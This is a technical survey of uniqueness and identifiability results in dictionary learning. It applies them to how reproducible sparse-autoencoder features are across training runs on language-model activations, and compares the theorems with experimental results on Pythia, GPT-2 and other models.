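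Sparsity matters here only through the weights. If x_i is ±1 with probability p and otherwise zero, then w_i = p − 3p². This weight is about 0.0095 for p = 40/4,096 and zero for p = 1/3, where the column disappears from K. A Gaussian coefficient also has weight zero, but *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) shows that one column with a Gaussian coefficient can still be recovered from C. Its theorem covers up to n(n − 1)/2 + 1 generic columns in n dimensions, or 294,529 for n = 768.

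### Sampling error and perturbed columns

As with other moment tensors, N samples give only an approximation K + E, where the size of the error tensor E is proportional to 1/√N.

The following rough estimate of the noise is original to this report. With 40 coefficients of ±1 and nearly orthogonal columns of length one, y ⊗ y ⊗ y ⊗ y has size about 40² = 1,600, so E has size about 1,600/√N. Each term w_i a_i^⊗4 has size only 0.0095, so reducing the noise to the size of one term takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ samples. The known smoothed algorithms tolerate even less noise than that.

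Bhaskara and colleagues analysed a robust version of Cardoso's method that recovers up to a constant times n² columns from K when the columns are perturbed as in the smoothed model. So if the coefficients are independent and no weight is too close to zero, we can learn a perturbed dictionary in polynomial time, even if its columns overlap heavily. Navin Goyal, Santosh Vempala and Ying Xiao had already proved a smoothed result for overcomplete independent component analysis in 2014.

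### The extra terms from dependent coefficients

Suppose now that the nonzero coefficients still have independent random signs, with values ±1, but that the supports follow some pattern. Let q_i be the probability that column i is in the support, and q_ij the probability that columns i and j both are. The mixed terms no longer cancel. For every pair of columns, K also contains

(q_ij − q_i q_j) times the sum of the six rearrangements of a_i ⊗ a_i ⊗ a_j ⊗ a_j.

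Some dependence is harmless. If every sample uses exactly k columns, chosen uniformly at random, then q_ij is the same for all pairs, and subtracting a slightly different multiple of the covariance products removes all the mixed terms. But if some pairs of features occur together more often than others, q_ij varies and no single multiple removes them all. For two features that always occur together, with frequency q, the mixed terms have weight q − q², larger than the weight q − 3q² of the terms we want.

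*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves generic identifiability under a range of assumptions weaker than independence. The weakest is close to pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one coefficient does not change the expected value of another. Random signs guarantee pairwise mean independence whatever the supports are. But the theorem applies only to orthogonal dictionaries, so it does not cover overcomplete ones.

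### Algorithms for random supports

Most polynomial-time algorithms for dictionary learning assume that the supports are close to random. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan trace these algorithms to work by Daniel Spielman and colleagues on square dictionaries with about √n nonzero coefficients per sample. With random supports, the rows of X are the sparsest vectors in the row space of Y, and linear programming can find them.

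Sanjeev Arora and colleagues and, independently, Alekh Agarwal and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time recovery guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries. Their dictionaries must be incoherent, meaning that any two unit-length columns have an inner product of at most μ/√n for a small μ. For random columns, μ is about √(log m). Arora's group connected two samples whenever their inner product was large, which suggests that their supports share a column. Each column then corresponds to a community of connected samples.

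Boaz Barak and colleagues instead reduced the problem to decomposing a noisy tensor and solved that with sum-of-squares methods. Tengyu Ma and colleagues later made this approach faster for dictionaries with a small spectral norm σ (the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector).

| Algorithm | Dictionary | Nonzero coefficients, apart from logarithms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square, invertible | √n | Polynomial |
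| Arora and colleagues | Overcomplete, incoherent | √n | Polynomial |
| Barak and colleagues, Ma and colleagues | Overcomplete, incoherent | n | Quasi-polynomial, or polynomial if σ is constant |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, random supports only | Overcomplete, incoherent | n^(2/3) | Polynomial |

For the overcomplete results, the limits shrink as m/n and μ grow.

### The semi-random model

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan wanted to keep the supports as free as possible. With no restriction at all, recovery is impossible, because a column that hardly ever occurs leaves no trace. Their model therefore generates N samples as follows:

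1. For a small share β of the samples, the supports are random.
2. An adversary looks at those supports and chooses the supports of all the other samples, with at most k columns in each.
3. Every nonzero coefficient, in both groups, gets an independent random value from a symmetric distribution on [−C, −1] and [1, C].
4. The samples are shuffled, so the algorithm cannot tell which ones were random.

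The random samples alone would determine the dictionary, and the adversary only adds more valid combinations of the dictionary's columns. These additions can still make the older algorithms fail, because those algorithms rely on averages over the whole data set. If the adversary makes a group of columns occur together most of the time, the average used by one of Arora's algorithms can point towards the sum of the group instead of any single column.

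### Testing one candidate at a time

The new algorithm gets around this with a test for single columns. It takes a candidate vector z of length one and computes |z·y| for every sample. If z is a column a_i, then

z·y = x_i + Σ x_j (a_i·a_j), summed over j ≠ i.

The sum is almost always small if A nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse code. (This is the restricted isometry property, which is much stronger than the spark condition.) So |z·y| is close to zero when the sample lacks column i, and at least about 1 when the sample contains it. The test accepts z if nearly all the values fall into these two groups and a reasonable number fall into the upper one.

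For a wrong z, some values should land in the gap. Suppose first that z has only a small inner product with every column, so that z·y is a sum of many small terms with random signs. Take a sample in which this sum is close to 1, and flip each sign with probability 1/3. The sum drops to about 1/3 on average, and the flipped signs were just as likely as the original ones. Values near 1/3 must therefore be about as common as values near 1. (This works when 1 is far out in the tail of the distribution. Closer to the centre, the proof uses the central limit theorem.)

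To reject a z that has a large inner product with a few columns, the test needs samples that contain exactly one of those columns. For example, suppose the columns are orthogonal, the nonzero coefficients are ±1 and z = (a₁ + a₂)/√2. A sample with only one of the two columns gives |z·y| = 0.71, so the test rejects z. But if the two columns always occur together, |z·y| is always 0 or 1.41, and the test accepts z when C is above 1.41.

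Once a candidate passes, the algorithm averages all samples with z·y ≥ 1/2. The other columns appear with random signs and cancel out, so the average points along the true column. With enough samples, this estimate is as accurate as desired.

### How much variety the supports need

The test leads directly to a uniqueness theorem. Assume that for every column i, and every small set of other columns, a share q of the samples contain i and none of that set. Small here means at most a power of log m. Then running the test on a fine grid of unit vectors finds every column to within ε. This takes exponential time but only a polynomial number of samples, proportional to

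knm/(ε³q),

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the distribution of the values. For n = 768, m = 4,096, k = 40 and ε = 0.1, with q about 0.005 as for random supports, this expression is about 3 × 10¹³. That is still a lot of data, but it is nowhere near 10¹⁰¹.

If all the values are ±1, another condition is enough: every three columns must occur together in some share of the samples. Occurring together in pairs does not suffice, as Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan show with four orthogonal columns a₁, …, a₄ and the alternative

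b₁ = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/2, b₂ = (a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)/2,
b₃ = (a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄)/2, b₄ = (a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)/2.

Suppose that every sample uses exactly two of the four columns, with all six pairs equally likely. Every signed pair of a's is also a signed pair of b's (a₁ + a₂ = b₁ + b₂, a₁ − a₂ = b₃ + b₄ and so on), so the two dictionaries produce the same distribution of data. With k/4 such blocks of four columns, the number of indistinguishable dictionaries grows exponentially in k.

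### The full algorithm and its limits

A grid search takes too long, so the polynomial-time algorithm generates its candidates from the data. It picks a group of 15 samples u₁, …, u₁₅ and computes the average of

(u₁·y)(u₂·y)⋯(u₁₅·y) y

over the data. If all 15 supports contain column i, the weights favour samples that contain it too, and for suitable random groups the average points close to a_i. The algorithm tries many groups and lets the test throw out the bad candidates, which is why the adversary's misleading averages do no damage. This finds only columns that occur nearly as often as the most frequent one. A linear program then reweights the samples so that some undiscovered column becomes the most frequent, and the search starts again.

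The theorem guarantees recovery of all columns to any inverse-polynomial accuracy for k up to √n divided by powers of μ, σ, m/n and log m. The share β of random samples affects only how many samples are needed. Each sample may also contain an error of inverse-polynomial size.

I would not read much into this guarantee at the size of a real dictionary. The theorem limits k to √n divided by at least the 16th power of σ². For n = 768, √n is only 28, and σ² is at least m/n, or 5.3 for m = 4,096 columns, so the limit is far below 1. The uniqueness theorem has a similar problem because it needs k below n divided by more than log⁴ m, which is about 4,800 here. The search also takes a lot of computation, since with random supports and k = 40, only about one in 10³⁰ groups of 15 samples shares a given column.

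The model also gives the adversary no control over the values, which must be independent, symmetric and bounded away from zero. Features whose strengths rise and fall together violate independence, and features that are often only weakly active violate the bound away from zero.

### Smoothing the columns does not vary the supports

The columns of the dictionary and the supports of the codes can each be random. Noise in the columns prevents bad geometry, such as nearly parallel columns, but it adds no new combinations of columns to the data.

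Take two features that always occur together, with coefficients x₁ and x₂ that are independent standard Gaussians whenever the features are present. Replace their columns by

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2.

The coefficients become (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which are again independent standard Gaussians. The data therefore have the same distribution under both dictionaries, so no number of samples can distinguish them. If noise shifts a₁ and a₂, the same formulas applied to the shifted columns again give a second dictionary that fits equally well. Rescaling b₁ and b₂ to length one only changes the variances of their coefficients. Garfinkle and Hillar's support condition fails here because every support that contains one of the columns also contains the other.

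The problem also appears in the fourth cumulant. The two features contribute to K only through the matrix a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ, so the rotation problem of matrix factorization recurs. If a₁ and a₂ are orthonormal, the shortest decomposition of their part of K has three terms, along directions 60 degrees apart in the plane of a₁ and a₂. Rotating all three together by any angle gives another decomposition of the same length, so a decomposition algorithm could return three columns for two features.

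The outcome depends on how x₁ and x₂ are distributed. If they are always ±1, the two features produce only the four points ±a₁ ± a₂. The condition on triples can then hold, and it singles out a₁ and a₂ among dictionaries with columns of length one and values of ±1. But without those restrictions, the columns a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ fit the same points with one nonzero coefficient instead of two, so a method that looks for the sparsest codes would select them.

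Even a small share of samples in which each feature appears without the other can restore uniqueness. But the mixed terms in K remain large, so the cumulant method can still fail to recover a dictionary that the data determine.

Random supports do not make up for coherent columns either. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan assume incoherence, and smoothing does not create it. Two columns 10 degrees apart still have an inner product of about 0.98 after typical shifts of size 0.1. Their theorem therefore does not cover perturbed dictionaries in general, and the smoothed cumulant result does not cover dependent supports. No smoothed or semi-random guarantee for dictionary learning from 2025 or 2026 seems to close this gap. The closest recent title, *Smoothed analysis in compressed sensing* (2025), concerns a problem where the dictionary is known and only the codes must be recovered.

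## How reproducible the features of sparse autoencoders are

None of the recovery theorems covers a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a real language model, but one consequence of uniqueness is easy to test. If the activations determine the dictionary, two training runs that start from different random weights should learn nearly the same columns. In published comparisons, the share of columns that reappear across runs ranges from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on the network, the type and size of SAE, and the test for a match. Even when the columns agree well, the two trained SAEs can activate different features on the same input.

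### Matching two dictionaries

The order of a dictionary's columns is arbitrary, so researchers must pair up the columns of two dictionaries before comparing them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. For columns of length one, the cosine similarity is the inner product. Researchers then either count the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7, or report the average similarity.

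A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the best match for a random direction among 32,768 random columns has a similarity of only about 0.15. But the threshold is lenient, because it accepts columns 45 degrees apart. In the earlier example of two features that always occur together, the columns (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2 explain the data as well as a₁ and a₂ do. If a₁ and a₂ are orthonormal, a₁ has a similarity of 0.707 with both new columns, and a₂ has a similarity of 0.707 with the first. The test would therefore count both features as reproduced in a dictionary that contains neither.

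Researchers compare codes by applying the same pairing to the features that each SAE activates on an input. The support overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. If each code has 40 active features, an overlap of 0.4 means that the codes share about 23.

### The share of features that two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 columns on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of each code. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the encoders and the decoders separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a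 similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 columns on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent.

When Paulo and Belrose did nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This percentage fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

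Many unmatched features look meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the feature was active, but the feature's similarity to its partner in the other run was 0.10. A convincing explanation of a feature is therefore poor evidence that another run would find it.

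Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 columns and k = 64 on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each column of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a column with a similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 percent.

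Individual unstable features matter less than stable ones. They are active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Switching off the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones. Unstable features also respond more often to fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

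The type of SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on code size | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
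| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 50% | 12% |

The version with a penalty is the most reproducible but explains the least variance. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with such a penalty than with TopK, and they cite earlier work in which smaller SAEs of this type, trained on GPT-2, shared more than 90 percent of their features across runs. But reproducibility does not make the features truer, because a penalty may single out one dictionary among many that the data allow, just as the orthogonality requirement singles out one factorization in the singular value decomposition.

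The columns of the unstable features concentrate in a subspace whose effective dimension is 59 to 65 percent of the full space, compared with about 80 percent for stable features. The main directions of this subspace in one run also describe the unstable columns of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often learn different bases for the same subspace, as in the rotation problem, though they state that their results do not prove this for every unstable feature. Their explanation is plausible, but in GPT-2's 768 dimensions the subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, so knowing the subspace reveals little about any single feature.

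All these runs used the same data in the same order. Runs on different text would also differ by sampling error, so the real reproducibility is probably somewhat lower.

### An average score and the spark condition

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should make consistency between runs a standard test for SAEs. They measure consistency by pairing the features of two runs with Hungarian matching and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. They present the score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations as evidence that high consistency is attainable.

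This score is compatible with the low percentages that Paulo and Belrose report. If 40 percent of the pairs have a similarity of 0.98 and the rest have 0.68, the average is 0.80, but only 40 percent pass the threshold of 0.7.

The score also has to be compared with what chance would give. Song and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with a known dictionary of 16 random columns in 8 dimensions and three active features per point. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. But in so few dimensions, two unrelated random dictionaries would score about 0.6 (this report's estimate), so the standard SAEs did hardly better than chance. For 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions, the chance baseline is at most about 0.14.

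Song and colleagues explain the success of TopK using Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, which requires the spark condition. They derive that condition from a "round-trip property", which means that if we decode any k-sparse code f and encode the result, we get f back. Two different k-sparse codes then cannot give the same data point, because the encoder would have to return both.

Zero reconstruction error implies the round-trip property if the encoder's outputs on the data include every k-sparse code. Any such code f is then the encoding of some data point x, so decoding f gives x, and encoding x gives f again. An SAE that meets both requirements therefore satisfies the spark condition.

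Neither requirement is realistic for a language model. Even a small SAE has far too many possible supports for any data set to include every code, and trained SAEs always leave some reconstruction error. The spark condition has no margin, so it does not limit the effect of that error.

The data in the synthetic experiment determine the dictionary uniquely. By Hillar and Sommer's result for random codes, four data points on each of the 560 possible supports are enough for this, and the experiment has 50,000 points, or about 89 per support. The standard SAE still failed to find the dictionary.

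### One dictionary, two sets of codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that two encoders with identical dictionaries can still produce different codes. For k = 2, their construction uses four columns in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), and the vectors (1, κ) and (κ, 1) scaled to length one, where κ is between 0 and 1. Every point in the plane can be written as a combination of the first two columns or of the last two, so one encoder could always use the first pair and another the second. Their reconstructions would be identical, but they would never activate the same feature.

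For larger k, the construction adds k − 2 directions that both encoders share. By the theorem, for every continuous encoder used with this dictionary, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs, as long as the inputs involve the ambiguous plane.

The theorem concerns one specially built dictionary whose columns all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. This dictionary therefore violates the spark condition, which almost every dictionary satisfies if 2k is at most the dimension. The theorem shows that researchers must measure codes separately from columns, but it does not show that trained dictionaries have this defect.

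### Approximate restricted isometry

What a dictionary needs for stable codes is a safe distance from such ambiguities. The restricted isometry property requires that

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every sufficiently sparse vector z, where D is the dictionary and δ is below 1. If this holds for all vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries, k-sparse codes that differ substantially must give substantially different data points.

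Nobody can check this inequality for all sets of 80 columns out of 4,096, so Nelson and colleagues introduce the approximate restricted isometry property, which requires it only for unions of two supports that occur in the data. The resulting guarantee therefore covers only inputs from the same distribution.

For a set S of columns, let G be the matrix of their inner products. The smallest possible δ for that set is the largest distance of any eigenvalue of G from 1. Nelson and colleagues measure the average squared distance instead, which equals

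tr(G²)/|S| − 1,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is cheap enough to use as a penalty during training. For each input, they compute it for the 2k features with the largest values before the encoder discards all but k.

The standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M averages 0.183, and a modified version with the penalty averages 0.114. The expected value for 80 random columns in 768 dimensions is 79/768, or about 0.103.

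δ depends on the most extreme eigenvalue, so a low average does not establish the condition. For 80 random columns, random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between about 0.46 and 1.75, which makes δ about 0.75. If the eigenvalues of the trained dictionaries follow the same pattern, the standard dictionary's average of 0.183 implies a largest eigenvalue near 2.04 and therefore a δ greater than 1. The modified dictionary's average of 0.114 implies a δ of about 0.79. This rough estimate, which is original to this report, suggests that the standard dictionary may fail the condition that the modified one meets.

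### A theorem about pairs of trained SAEs

Nelson and colleagues' main theorem considers two SAEs with k-sparse codes that reconstruct every data point to within ε. It assumes that:

1. Both dictionaries satisfy the approximate restricted isometry property for some δ < 1.
2. For every column, the data include two supports that have only that column in common. No two columns may always occur together.
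3. The codes on each support vary in all k directions, so that they fill a region of positive volume with at least some minimum density.
4. The data are bounded, and ε is below an explicit limit.

After reordering and sign changes, each column of one dictionary then lies within

2(1 + 2/α)η, where η = 2√k · ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)),

of its partner in the other. Here α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²), and ζ measures the variety of the codes, as the smallest singular value of a suitable set of k codes. The difference between the two codes of any data point is also bounded by a formula that goes to zero with ε.

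The proof matches and intersects subspaces in the same way as Garfinkle and Hillar's. The isometry property keeps different subspaces well apart, so the intersections are not too sensitive to error. Unlike Garfinkle and Hillar, Nelson and colleagues require the rival dictionary to be well conditioned too, which is reasonable when the rival comes from another run of the same method.

They found a gap in the published proof while formalizing it in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. Their original assumption guaranteed varied codes on each support of the first SAE, but the proof needs varied codes that also share a support in the second SAE. The third assumption above fixes this. The Lean proof assumes a version of this condition rather than deriving it from the assumption about probabilities.

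The explicit limit on ε is very strict, at about 0.001ζ for k = 40 and δ = 0.75. For codes of length one, ζ is at most 1, so the squared error would have to be below about 10⁻⁶ on every data point. The Pythia SAEs have an average squared error of about 0.15 to 0.18 on activations of length one.

The proof guarantees only a much smaller ζ. To find points that share a support in the second SAE, it again allows for all C(4096, 40) possible supports, then raises a quantity of order 1/C(4096, 40) to the 40th power. Putting these numbers into the paper's formula gives a ζ below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ times the maximum code length (an original calculation). The theorem identifies conditions that favour reproducibility, but it cannot certify that any SAE of this size is reproducible.

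### Stable columns and stable codes in practice

Nelson and colleagues trained four SAE variants with 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions and k = 40:

- **TopK**, the standard version, with only positive coefficients.
- **Signed TopK**, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values.
- **Signed TopK with the isometry penalty**.
- **All of these changes plus a five-step encoder**, which repeatedly corrects its own code.

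They trained each variant several times with different seeds, on synthetic data and on activations from Pythia-160M. In the main synthetic setting, the true dictionary has 4,096 independent random directions, and the data contain no noise.

The last column of the table below shows the support overlap when orthogonal matching pursuit replaces the encoder. This classical algorithm builds a code by adding one dictionary column at a time, always choosing the one that best fits the remaining error.

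| Data and variant | Squared error | Column similarity | Support overlap | Overlap with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic, signed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, signed + penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, all changes | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
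| Pythia, signed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia, signed + penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia, all changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

Stable columns do not ensure stable codes, as the signed variant shows on synthetic data. Its columns have an average similarity of 0.935, but two runs share only about 26 of the 40 active features on a typical input. With all the changes, both the columns and the codes are almost perfectly reproducible.

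On Pythia, two standard SAEs share about 23 of 40 active features. Allowing negative coefficients raises this to about 31. The five-step encoder, which was decisive on synthetic data, gives the lowest reconstruction error of the four variants but also the fewest shared features, about 22. Nelson and colleagues found the same drop in reproducibility on DINOv2, an image model.

### Why do the runs disagree?

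At least four things could cause the disagreement: an encoder too weak to find good codes, training that gets stuck, data that do not follow the sparse model, or many dictionaries that fit almost equally well.

Matching pursuit tests the encoder by computing new codes from the same learned dictionaries. On synthetic data, it raises the overlap for the signed variant from 0.487 to 0.914, so the encoder was clearly causing the low overlap. On Pythia, it lowers the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. This doesn't prove that the dictionary is ambiguous, because matching pursuit is a greedy method that need not find the best code. But the five-step encoder also didn't help on Pythia, so a weak encoder is unlikely to be the main cause of the low overlap there.

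Experiments with a known dictionary can expose training failures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, each active with the same small probability. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of the features. BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features per batch instead of per input, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though they explained about 67 percent of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data identify the features, so BatchTopK failed because of how it trains.

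When Korznikov and colleagues made some features far more common than others, as in real text, TopK's recovery fell to 43 percent and the other three types' recovery fell to between 7 and 9 percent. All four explained 71 percent of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, a pattern similar to the one Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

On real activations, longer training reduces feature instability only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent. So unfinished training does not fully explain the instability. A run could still be stuck in a poor solution that further training would not improve.

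A mismatch between model and data can also cause disagreement. In Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, half the coefficients are negative, which standard TopK cannot represent with one column per feature. Allowing negative coefficients raised the column similarity from 0.606 to 0.935. For their most expressive variant, agreement depends strongly on the data. Its column similarity and support overlap are 0.999 and 0.997 for independent random features, 0.932 and 0.873 when the true features form clusters of similar directions, and 0.797 and 0.375 on Pythia. The squared error rises from 0.001 to 0.040 to 0.148 across these three cases.

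None of the variants found a precise 40-sparse description of Pythia's activations with 4,096 columns. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may be too small. However, Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less between runs, so adding columns may not help. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee also weakens when a dictionary has too many columns.

Reproducible features seem to reflect something the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic explanations of the features could still score well, so their scores did not distinguish the random model from a trained one.

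The remaining possibility is that the optimum is nearly flat, so very different dictionaries fit almost equally well. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which every column had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance in activations of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones. If two such dictionaries start from independent, uniformly random directions in that model's 2,304 dimensions, it is very unlikely that any column of one has a similarity above 0.6 with any column of the other (an original estimate). Two dictionaries can therefore have no matches at the usual threshold, yet each explain only about six percentage points less variance than a fully trained one.

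Gerasimov and colleagues provided evidence closer to the optimum by pooling columns from several runs, building a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones and training it briefly. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE but explained nearly as much variance. The candidates are also hard to tell apart by usefulness. In Nelson and colleagues' tests of how well a few features can detect known concepts, all four Pythia variants had accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909.

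Robust identifiability would require any two dictionaries that fit the activations about equally well to be close to each other. The seed experiments show that this is false for many columns at the errors that trained SAEs reach. It might still be true at much lower errors, if the activations have a sparse description that accurate.

The data can contain information about the features even when the optimum is flat. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Any three features in that plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but the columns for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Gerasimov and colleagues then selected the inputs in which only one of these 20 unstable features was active. By grouping those inputs according to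 what the other features left unexplained, they partly recovered the true directions.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization causes most of the remaining disagreement on real activations. A nearly flat optimum would explain their results at least as well, since their most accurate variant is also the least reproducible. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know the lowest error that a dictionary of that size can reach on real activations, which nobody knows.

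## Which notion of uniqueness a claim of canonical features needs

Different training runs learn partly different dictionaries, but that alone does not refute the claim that a network has canonical features, because the training method may cause the differences. Perfect agreement between runs would not prove the claim either, because canonical features must be complete and atomic as well as unique. The uniqueness theorems address only the last of these requirements, for one dictionary size and sparsity level at a time.

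### Missing features and composite features

Leask and colleagues call a set of units unique if it has no variants, complete if it includes every necessary feature, and atomic if no unit splits into smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes. Eight were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and had 768 to 98,304 columns, and two were trained on Gemma 2 2B.

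SAE stitching tests completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the squared error of the reconstruction. A drop in error means the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, while a rise means the smaller SAE already represents that information and the stitched SAE counts it twice. There are too many combinations to test, so the method uses similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, features whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error.

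By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with the SAE half its size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 3.29 on inputs where this feature is active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differs less, at 2.52 and 2.23. So some of the smaller SAE's error comes from lacking features altogether, not only from representing the right features imprecisely.

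Some of the 657 might also have appeared in a second SAE with 768 columns, since runs of the same size differ too. Earlier work found high agreement between small SAEs on GPT-2, which suggests that this effect is modest. The experiment shows that the small SAEs are incomplete, but it cannot show that SAEs of every size would be.

Leask and colleagues tested atomicity by training a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 columns of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 columns and used about four of them to describe each feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of such parts picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance.

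The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance of the columns. That is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than 10 percent of a random vector, by a rough estimate made for this report. Because 45 percent remains unexplained, the experiment shows that many features share parts with others, but not that they consist entirely of shared parts.

### One data set, several dictionaries

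Leask and colleagues illustrate composite features with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six columns, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine columns, one for each combination, and activate only one for the same blue square. Training for sparsity favours the nine combination columns, even though the six colour and shape columns are more basic.

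Whether the data determine the six columns depends on how the strengths of the features vary. What follows is an original extension of the example. If every colour and shape always has strength 1, there are only nine data points, and both dictionaries fit them exactly. The six columns are not unique either, because adding the same vector to all three colour columns and subtracting it from all three shape columns leaves every sum unchanged.

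Suppose instead that the strengths vary independently and the six directions are linearly independent. The data then fill nine planes, one for each combination, and the three planes that involve blue meet only in the line through the blue direction. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem applies with k = 2 and every column in r = 3 supports. It requires 16 points on each plane, any two of them linearly independent, so 144 points in total are enough to determine the six columns.

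This uniqueness holds only among dictionaries with six columns and two active features. A dictionary with 18 columns can consist of any two independent vectors from each of the nine planes. It also fits the data exactly with two active features, but it need not contain any colour or shape. Garfinkle and Hillar note that some upper limit on the number of columns is unavoidable, because a dictionary with one column for every data point fits any data.

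The theorem assumes that the dictionary reproduces all the data, so it does not test completeness. It also does not address atomicity, since the same vector can be a uniquely determined column at one dictionary size and a combination of columns at another.

### Three views of the disagreement

One response to the disagreement between runs is that true features exist and training fails to find them. The generic theorems matter most on this existence view. They imply that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed list of directions, with enough variety in the codes, then almost every such list is the only one that fits. Disagreement between SAEs does not show that there is nothing to find, because the training method may have failed. For example, BatchTopK SAEs missed nearly all the features in synthetic data, even though the data determined them.

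On the stability view, a unique answer is useless if very different answers fit almost as well, as with the tensors whose terms are unique but highly unstable. Anyone who claims to have found the features must therefore show that no very different dictionary fits about as well as theirs. Nelson and colleagues similarly call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs.

Both views assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed list of vectors, which may not be true. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, considers it unclear whether networks represent information this way. Nelson and colleagues describe an SAE as approximating a curved surface with flat patches. If that is right, every run could produce the same patches, and they would still be only a convenient approximation of the surface.

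On the pragmatic view, researchers should choose a dictionary that suits their purpose. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that researchers invoke uniqueness, completeness and atomicity without specifying what the features are for. They start from the aim of explaining a model's decisions to people and derive five requirements: no duplicate features, no missing concepts, one concept per feature, no unused features, and few active features per input. Agreement between runs is not among them. Leask and colleagues also advise choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

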